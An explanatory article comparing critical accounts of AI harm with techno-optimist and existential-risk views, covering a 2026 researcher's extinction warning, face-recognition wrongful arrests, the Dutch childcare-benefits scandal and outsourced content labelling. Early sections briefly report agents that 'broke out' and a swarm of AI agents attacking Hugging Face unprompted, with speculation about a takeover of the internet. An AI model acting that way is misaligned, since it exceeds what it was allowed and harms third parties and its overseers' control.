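# Surveillance, alienation and medicalisation: critical accounts of AI harm compared with techno-optimism and existential risk

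## The dispute and its three camps

Critical accounts of AI harm describe what artificial intelligence does to people who work under it, receive care through it or are monitored by it. The researchers who write them, usually called critical scholars, study AI through power, labour, inequality and institutions, and take much of their vocabulary from social theory, especially the concepts of surveillance, alienation and medicalisation. Two other groups describe the technology very differently. Techno-optimists hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that slowing AI does more harm than good. Researchers who worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. Many critical scholars think both groups draw attention to speculative futures and away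 from harm that has already happened. Parts of this dispute go back to the 2010s, and it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years in AI research there and at its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means a system that outperforms people at practically everything, and a self-improving one would also build its successors. According to Coxon, AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin,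 2026).

Several researchers backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, and his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

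All of this is testimony about belief, and it carries some weight. Critics often say that AI companies advertise danger to make their products look powerful, but Coxon was badly placed to profit from that. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Still, a sincere belief can be wrong, and Coxon published no documents. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he named no project to shut down, gave no example of managers disregarding a warning and proposed no law. Her complaint fits what he said about company conduct, since emails could show that a company had ignored its own safety staff. His claim about extinction would need another kind of evidence, because the event has not happened.

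The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that he attributed it to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could handle any harms. Michael was not neutral, since his department was in a court fight with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had insisted on limiting the military's use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had a different reason for pressing on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him on the day of Coxon's post: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

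The heads of several AI companies took the opposite position, and the idea was not new to them. In late July, employees of the leading labs had published an open letter about tools for slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026) put the total above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

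On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gave an hour-by-hour account of the day and reported an early objection from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by dominant firms to bend the rules in their favour. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that week that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also objected to a coordinated slowdown.

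In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for a slower pace, with model training continuing, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei conceded that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to bring in authoritarian governments, especially China.

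A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers start with a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, and often nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. Such a model may rank job applicants, match a face to a photograph or, in the case of a language model, continue a text. An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, that software connects to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the action it produces, feeds back the result and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Much of the harm that critical scholars have recorded comes from models that score or classify people, where an employer, hospital or police force then acts on the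 output. The break-outs of summer 2026 came from agents, which can take many steps without human involvement between them.

### What each camp looks for

The people arguing in September were responding to largely the same events, but they differed in their framing. A framing is a way of describing a technology that determines which effects count, who is responsible and what should be done.

| Camp | What counts as evidence | Whom it holds responsible | What it wants done |
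|---|---|---|---|
| Critical scholars | Studies of systems in use, court findings, official inquiries, accounts from the people affected | The companies and public bodies that build, sell and use the systems, and the incentives they work under | Binding regulation, enforcement and liability; sometimes withdrawal of a system |
| Techno-optimists | The record of earlier technologies, measured gains, forecasts of medical and economic benefit | Those who delay useful technology | Fast development, with markets and existing law to correct harms |
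| Existential-risk researchers | Model behaviour in tests, incidents such as break-outs, trends in capability, experts' probability estimates | Developers racing one another, and governments that let them | Slower development, outside evaluation, international agreement; for some, a halt |

Dave Karpf's reply to Amodei, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), shows substantial agreement between two camps. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and believes that Amodei means what he writes, but he rejects letting the industry design its own supervision. Amodei compares his proposed embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that someone with a desk at Anthropic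 and the same skills as the staff, but a fifth of their pay, will sooner or later apply for a job there. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, as a precedent. Karpf would prefer the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, to enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for what their products do. His evidence is about how firms behave, so it would bear on the proposal even if every fear in Amodei's essay were sound.

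None of the camps is united. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, while other critics see hype meant to secure a higher valuation. Some critics, many of them journalists, focus mostly on more immediate grievances. Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, groups the revolt against data centres with opposition to Flock, a maker of licence-plate cameras, and to camera-equipped glasses. Opponents of a slowdown also had different reasons. Bessent's argument concerns a rival state and would hold even if AI did little for human welfare, so it is not strictly techno-optimism, though it leads to the same policy.

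People who fear catastrophe disagree partly about Anthropic. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to be first because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Hubinger shares the fear of catastrophe but thinks the company is trying its best.

Amodei belongs to two camps. The essay in which he warns of a captured internet opens by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In an earlier warning, published in January 2026, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he was proposing legislation, including audits and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. He also called stopping or pausing AI development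 "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would get there first and because the benefits are so large. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, finds this exasperating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the happy outcome and barely argues for it.

Amodei's high expectations for AI are compatible with his fears about it, and both rest on the premise that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Critical scholars often doubt that premise, or that it should set the agenda, which is one reason they tend to treat optimists and doomsayers as closer to each other than either group would like.

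### How the dispute developed

The critical literature began with case studies. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil examined scoring systems in schools, lending and policing. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) covered racist and sexist search results, and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) covered automated decisions about welfare, housing and child protection. A recurring finding was that a system built on the records of an unequal society tends to reproduce the inequality while looking neutral. By then people were also writing about extinction from AI, but their work circulated mostly among philosophers, some AI researchers and the effective-altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

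Two short texts brought the dispute into the open in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No pause followed. Musk signed the letter but Amodei did not, and in 2026 Amodei still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Critics soon replied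 that scientists should attend to known harms. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had already said that societies can manage several risks at once.

Warnings from insiders then became almost routine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four notable departures or mass statements before Coxon's. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had a very similar message and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument and points instead to public anger over data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. He also invokes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility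 simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

The data-centre explanation is a journalist's interpretation of two trends that coincided, and no one has tested it. If it is correct, irritation at something present and local helped an extinction warning spread, which fits poorly with the idea that concerns about present harms and extinction compete for attention.

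### Harms, distinctions and lenses

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a documented harm, meaning harm from a deployed AI system for which there is a study, court finding, official inquiry, verified report or similar record. Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Coxon, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), carries the label "incident or hazard", although it records a warning. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It is well documented and affected a real company, but the agents were being tested and had not been released to customers. On a strict reading, it is a documented incident that falls just short of a documented harm.

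Participants also conflate three separate distinctions: whether a harm is present or future, whether it is certain or speculative, and whether it is local or global. Critics often write as if present harms were always certain and local, and future harms always speculative and global. But residents who fight a planned data centre are objecting to a future harm that is fairly certain and local. Such opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, by a count that Lichtenberg cites. Present harms can be uncertain, such as how much existing data centres have added to a particular household's electricity bill. Harms to individuals can add up to a global harm, as when a flawed hiring model is used on applicants in forty countries.

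The same test applies to Amodei's two predictions. He infers a future takeover of the internet from the attack on Hugging Face. The attack certainly happened and was limited to a few targets, while the takeover is speculative and would be worldwide. His prediction depends on whether that inference is sound, and the fact that the takeover lies in the future doesn't make it unsound. His prediction of cures for most major diseases within a decade is just as speculative, though people seldom demand as much evidence for a promised cure.

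Critical scholars use concepts from social theory, which may be called lenses, to identify and explain kinds of harm already on record. Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence, manage or sort them, and work on it grew out of studies of prisons, policing and the administrative state. Alienation is a person's separation from the product, the activity, the human capacities or the relationships that their work should express. The idea comes from nineteenth-century philosophy, above all from Karl Marx's early manuscripts. Medicalisation, a term from the later twentieth-century sociology of medicine, happens when people come to define and treat a non-medical problem as a medical one. The three concepts did not begin as parts of one theory, and a scholar can accept one without the others. For example, a scholar may think that surveillance describes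 a hospital's software exactly but that medicalisation does not describe it at all.

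## Surveillance and the people it misjudges

Surveillance is systematic and serves a purpose, which distinguishes it from loss of privacy and from data breaches, though people often confuse the three. People lose privacy when someone else sees or learns what they had good reason to keep to themselves. A neighbour who glances through a bedroom window causes such a loss, but he keeps no records and has no plan for what he saw. Surveillance can also occur where people give up little privacy in the ordinary sense, as when police log who meets whom in a public square every day. A data breach happens when outsiders get hold of records that somebody else collected. Surveillance needs no outsider, because the organisation that holds the records is usually the one watching.

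Chris Gilliard, an English professor who researches the surveillance of marginalised communities, rejects the idea, often implied by talk of data breaches, that personal data does no harm as long as it stays out of the wrong hands. In Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (2022), he says, "I don't think there are any right hands." He was talking about large stores of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as face and iris scans. As a general rule this is too strong. The definition of surveillance also covers tax offices and contact tracing in an epidemic, which most people would want to keep, so calling something surveillance doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

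### Three accounts of what surveillance does

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault based his model of surveillance on the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from the outer windows makes every prisoner visible from the tower, while blinds hide anyone inside. Because a prisoner can never tell whether he is being watched, he has to behave as if he always is, and eventually he polices himself even when the tower is empty. Foucault thought that schools, barracks, factories and hospitals disciplined people in much the same way, by observing them, comparing them with a norm and keeping records on them. His account depends on people knowing that someone may be watching, so it fits a driver who slows down near a speed camera but not a shopper who doesn't know that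 the shop uses face recognition.

In *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003), a collection he edited, the sociologist David Lyon argues that surveillance matters mainly because organisations use personal data to put people into categories, such as good customer or high risk, and then treat those categories differently. One person may pay more for insurance and another may be searched at every border, without either knowing why. Keeping personal data private gives people little protection, because an organisation can judge them by what it knows about others in their postcode.

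In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, formerly of Harvard Business School, argues that companies such as Google make money from watching their users. They record what users do and use part of this data to improve the service. Zuboff calls the rest "behavioural surplus". Machine learning turns the surplus into predictions of what each user will do soon, such as which advertisement they will click, and the companies sell those predictions to other businesses. Buyers pay more for more reliable predictions, so the companies gather more, and more varied, data from homes, cars and bodies. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game whose maker charged businesses for steering players to their doors.

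The early steps describe online advertising fairly well, but the last one, from prediction to control, has much weaker support. In 2014 researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 users to show fewer cheerful or fewer gloomy posts. The users' own posts shifted in the same direction, by about one word in a thousand. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) found a larger effect when they matched advertisements to personality, with up to 50% more purchases than from mismatched ones. But in one of their experiments, about three million people saw the advertisements and fewer than 400 bought anything. Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes what the companies tell advertisers about their own powers, when much of their hold over people comes from monopoly. Small effects can still matter when a company reaches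 billions of people, as in a close election, but they fall far short of control over any one person. This objection doesn't weaken Lyon's account, because an insurer can harm a customer with a poor prediction as easily as with a good one.

### What AI changes

Collecting information used to take less work than reading it. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and people still had to go through the files. Software now does much of that work. British police can compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that Clearview, which sells face searches to American police, claims to hold more than 70 billion images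 from the internet. Many of the people in them posted photographs long before face search was possible.

Models can also infer what a person never disclosed. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) trained a model on the Facebook "likes" of some 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because straight men far outnumber gay men in real populations, and a model that does well on pairs may still be wrong about most of the men it identifies as gay. Companies now attempt similar inferences about mood and health.

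Software can also act on the result, or prompt a person to act at once. Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted people because of an alert, threw some of them out and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists blames poor photographs and poor training as well as the software. Federal regulators found thousands of false matches and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. Employers similarly use scores to set the pace of work, and armies use them to select targets.

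### Why an accurate search finds so many innocent people

Suppose that the police have a picture of one offender and compare it with a database of one million faces. Their algorithm is good: when it compares two different people, it wrongly declares a match only once in 10,000 times. The expected number of false matches is then

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

If the offender is in the database and the algorithm finds him, the police have about 101 names, and a name picked at random has about a 1% chance of being his. If he isn't in the database, every name belongs to an innocent person. Nearly everyone the algorithm flags is innocent, even though it gets 99.99% of comparisons between strangers right, because innocent people so greatly outnumber offenders in the search. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect.

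*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the general formula for the chance of at least one false match, 1 − (1 − f)^N, where N is the number of faces in the database and f is the false-match rate. In the example, a false match is almost certain. To reduce the chance to about 10%, the police would need an algorithm that confuses two strangers only once in ten million comparisons. The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, which is true of most algorithms, but a significant minority adjust their scores so that a bigger database doesn't produce more false alarms.

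Good systems do much better than the one in the example, provided the pictures are good. In a NIST test that compared mugshots with 1.6 million other mugshots, the best algorithm of early 2025 raised a false alarm in about one search in 300 and missed a correct match in about one in 2,000, the Federation of American Scientists reports. But police rarely have a mugshot of an unknown suspect, and may have only a blurred image of someone in a hood. They also often search with no minimum similarity score and look through a ranked list of the closest faces. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, assumed lists of up to 200 candidates in its tests of British police software. Nearly everyone on such a list is innocent, however good the algorithm is, and whether they come under suspicion depends on what the officers do next.

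### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). A Kentucky case that reached a ruling in November appears to make 16, since the ACLU lists no Kentucky case. In 2024 Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, had counted at least seven people, nearly all of them Black. Black people still make up most of the known cases, but the newer ones include several white people.

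One of them is Kimberlee Williams, whose story Yu and Wessler describe in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. In the winter of 2019–20 someone impersonated account holders at banks in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private detectives. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but wrote to two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams. Detectives thought Williams looked like the woman in the image and obtained warrants without checking where Williams had been. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

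The detectives' comparison added very little. A search over a large database returns whoever looks most like the suspect, so an officer who then sees a resemblance is mostly repeating the search. Witnesses have the same problem when police put the software's match in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect. According to Yu and Wessler, at least seven of the wrongful arrests followed such a line-up.

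One case was the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom a restaurant employee picked out as the man who had tried to lure a child. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, another employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, and licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's car near the restaurant. The ACLU, which represents him, alleges that police kept this from the court. Defenders of surveillance could also cite his case, since the plate readers were a surveillance system and their data pointed to his innocence.

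Many police forces already tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. The department in the Kentucky case did too, but a detective there allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office has paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail.

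The known cases show that this harm is real and can be severe, but nobody knows how often it happens. The list of 16 known errors across the country can't be complete, because defendants may never learn that a face search led police to them. The warrant applications against Williams, for example, did not mention one. If the list were complete, errors would be a very small share of arrests, since New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it. At the other extreme, Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a lawsuit alleging thousands of unlawful arrests in one city, a claim no court has confirmed.

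Face recognition has spread to settings with less time for checking matches. According to a May 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, New Orleans police reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network, leading to dozens of arrests, although a city ordinance restricts face recognition to specific investigations after an incident. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses the technology to identify people and determine their immigration status. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead to a citizen being detained or deported. People in US deportation proceedings who can't afford a lawyer have no right to one from the state, as criminal defendants do, so there may be no lawyer to find the mistake.

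### Error gaps between groups

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the products on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Face recognition, which police use to find a person in a database, is a different task, so the study doesn't measure how often police searches go wrong.

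NIST tested recognition itself in 2019, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In comparisons of two faces, most of the algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African-American people than for white people, sometimes by a factor of 10 or even 100, MIT Technology Review reported. A false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, so these results bear much more directly on arrests.

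The newest NIST material, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), covers searches of a database of about 350,000 people and uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. In one example, East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as East European women, and in another, West African women did so about 19 times as often. In a third example, which seems to come from a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

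These ratios depend partly on who is in the database. It holds far fewer West African women than East European women, but over three times as many East Asian women, which gives an East Asian woman more chances of a false match. If most false matches occur within a group, a rough correction brings the gap to about 60-fold for East Asian women and about 50-fold for West African women. So the 19-fold gap understates how badly that algorithm distinguishes West African women, and the 200-fold gap exaggerates the problem for East Asian women.

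Police software in Britain has a similar record. NPL tested the algorithm behind face searches on the Police National Database, using 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. With no cut-off, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the testers searched for people whose photographs were not included, at a similarity cut-off of 0.8, the algorithm wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The figure for white people can rest on only one or two false alarms, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap this large is not due to chance. At a stricter cut-off of 0.9, there were no false alarms, and the algorithm still found the right person in 91.9% of searches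 for people whose photographs were included.

That result is good evidence for the view that errors can be engineered away, and other tests also support it. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test after its publication, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8% to 1.5%. The Federation of American Scientists reports that face-recognition errors in NIST's tests have generally halved every two years, and that some developers have greatly reduced the gaps between groups while others have let them grow.

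But a stricter setting helps only if someone chooses it. Wilding and Boffey found that British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office, the responsible ministry, has since bought another algorithm that it says shows "no statistically significant bias". That result does not rule out bias, because a test with too few people can miss a real difference.

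Better software may also lead police to run many more searches, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Human review helps less than one might expect, because the software is often better than people at matching faces and makes its mistakes on the hard cases, where people make them too. Stricter rules about evidence look more promising. After a settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, Detroit stopped letting officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition outright.

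### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received high-risk cases with no information about why the model had selected them.

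Officials ruined many families by stopping payments and reclaiming whole years of allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and later counts were higher. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data-protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

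The algorithm was only partly responsible for the scandal, though accounts often centre on it. The fraud that the authority was looking for existed. In 2013 the Dutch press had exposed gangs that collected benefits for people brought briefly from Bulgaria, and politicians demanded toughness. Some of the worst treatment began with investigations of whole childminding agencies, without any risk score. The authority reclaimed everything over a small mistake because of a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. An unbiased model would have subjected a different group of parents to the same treatment. The model helped decide who faced that treatment, and it made people without a Dutch passport more likely to be selected. Lyon's term "social sorting" describes this selection closely.

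Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, argues in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023) that AI practises "algorithmic violence". He means both the symbolic violence of ranking people as if the ranking were a fact of nature and the practical violence of acting against them on a prediction. In his account, AI extends the cruelties of existing bureaucracies to more people. Officials trust the score over what the person tells them, and people lose rights without due process. The Dutch case fits this description in nearly every detail.

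His wider claims hold up less well. He writes that the social benefits of AI are still speculative while the harms have been demonstrated, yet police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. He also denies that AI involves anything bordering on intelligence, which is very hard to believe given the systems of 2026. His argument about violence doesn't need that premise, since even a crude score can ruin a family. Nor does it need his remark that talk of existential risk "sucks attention from everyday harms", a claim about public debate that needs its own evidence.

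### A system that makes no mistakes

Nearly all the harm described so far involves error, discrimination or broken rules. Would anything still be wrong with a city's face-recognition network if it were accurate, lawful and applied to everyone equally?

Defenders of face recognition can point to successes besides the missing children. Investigators have used it to find victims of sex trafficking, and London's Metropolitan Police reports 100 arrests from fixed cameras, including a suspected kidnapper's. It is unclear how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or how many were guilty, so the total overstates the benefit by an unknown amount. There is still a benefit, and some of it goes to the people critics want to protect, who are often victims of crime themselves.

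Gilliard would answer that watching everyone equally does not mean treating everyone equally. He argues in the Carnegie Council interview that even in a society that watched everyone from the homeless to billionaires, power would bear down hardest on the most vulnerable, and the powerful would escape the consequences. This has some force, since someone who sleeps in the street breaks by-laws in front of a camera, while someone with a house can break the same rules indoors. A fixed fine can also cost a poor person a week's food when a rich person would not notice it. But these problems come from the by-laws and fines, which a city could change while keeping the cameras.

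Foucault's account gives a reason for concern that such reforms would not remove. People who know that the police can identify everyone at a demonstration may stay at home, even if nobody has misidentified or punished them. Greater accuracy would strengthen this effect, because people would have less reason to stay away if the network often failed to recognise them. Jonathon Penney (2016) found signs of a similar effect online. Visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. The study could not rule out every other cause, and reading an article is a smaller act than joining a protest.

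Requiring surveillance to be lawful also does little to protect people when the law itself is unjust. The Chinese government has used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and fewer errors would make this surveillance more harmful to them. Even a city with good laws would be building a system that a later government could use for other purposes.

These criticisms do not apply to every accurate system. Speed cameras are accurate, lawful and fairly impartial, and few people consider them unjust. They record one kind of act for one stated purpose, and drivers can challenge the fine in court. A network that can track anyone anywhere has no such limits unless someone imposes them, and its opponents can reasonably object to that power before anyone has misused it. They would still have to weigh that objection against the crimes the network would help police solve,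 but police forces seldom publish the figures they would need.

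## Alienation and the control of work

Employers also monitor people, and many use the records to decide how fast someone works, in what order and with what pauses. The concept of surveillance covers the recording, but it is less useful for describing what happens to a job, and to the person doing it, when someone else makes nearly every decision about the work. Critical scholars often use the concept of alienation to describe these effects.

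The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as a problematic separation between a subject and an object that belong together. The subject is usually a person, and the object can be another person, an institution, her work or even herself. Because the two must belong together, an architect who takes no interest in the constitution of a Pacific island isn't alienated from it, but one who stops caring about buildings after a lifetime of caring may well be alienated from them. Anyone who applies the concept to work therefore has to explain why a worker and her work belong together.

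### Marx's four forms in one Nairobi job

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx argued that free and conscious production is what makes people human. Animals build nests to meet an immediate need, whereas people also plan, make things they do not need and care whether the results are beautiful. A worker who sells this activity to an employer loses control of it. Marx thought this loss separates her from her product, from the activity of working, from her human capacities and from other people.

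All four forms of alienation apply to some extent to the work of labelling harmful text for ChatGPT. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project from internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labelled examples to train a model that detects such text, and built it into ChatGPT. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them longer than 1,000 words, while Sama said the number was 70.

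The labels produced by a worker on the team that handled violence belong to OpenAI, and so does the detector. Using ChatGPT would give her no control over either, just as a car worker who buys the model he assembles still has no say over the factory. Marx added that the product becomes a power over the people who made it. That is partly true here, because a detector trained on her labels can do some of the reading that an employer would otherwise pay her to do. But separation from the product is a weak complaint on its own, because most employees don't own what they make and many are happy with that.

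Her separation from the activity is more serious. Other people chose the categories and the pace, and she had to refer passages that called for real judgement upwards. Perrigo describes a labeller who could not tell whether an explicit story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the documents contain no reply. Marx also wrote that alienated work is only a means to satisfy needs outside the work itself. When Sama cancelled the project eight months early, workers objected that the work was how they provided for their families. That fits Marx's description, but it also means that they preferred the job to their alternatives.

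The work misuses the labeller's human capacities. She can't label a description of torture without understanding it, and understanding it takes the same imagination and sympathy that make it hard to forget. One of Perrigo's interviewees had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Other abilities go unused. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a man who had taught science to university students before he joined Sama to moderate Facebook posts, although the labour market may explain that more than the job does.

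The labeller is also separated from other people. She deals with OpenAI only through a contractor, and secrecy can cut her off from those at home. Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that many of Sama's Facebook moderators signed confidentiality agreements that stopped them from telling relatives, or even therapists, what was troubling them. Yet the work also brought people together. In May 2023, more than 150 data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. TIME reported that one of the organisers, Richard Mathenge, had spent months classifying toxic text for OpenAI.

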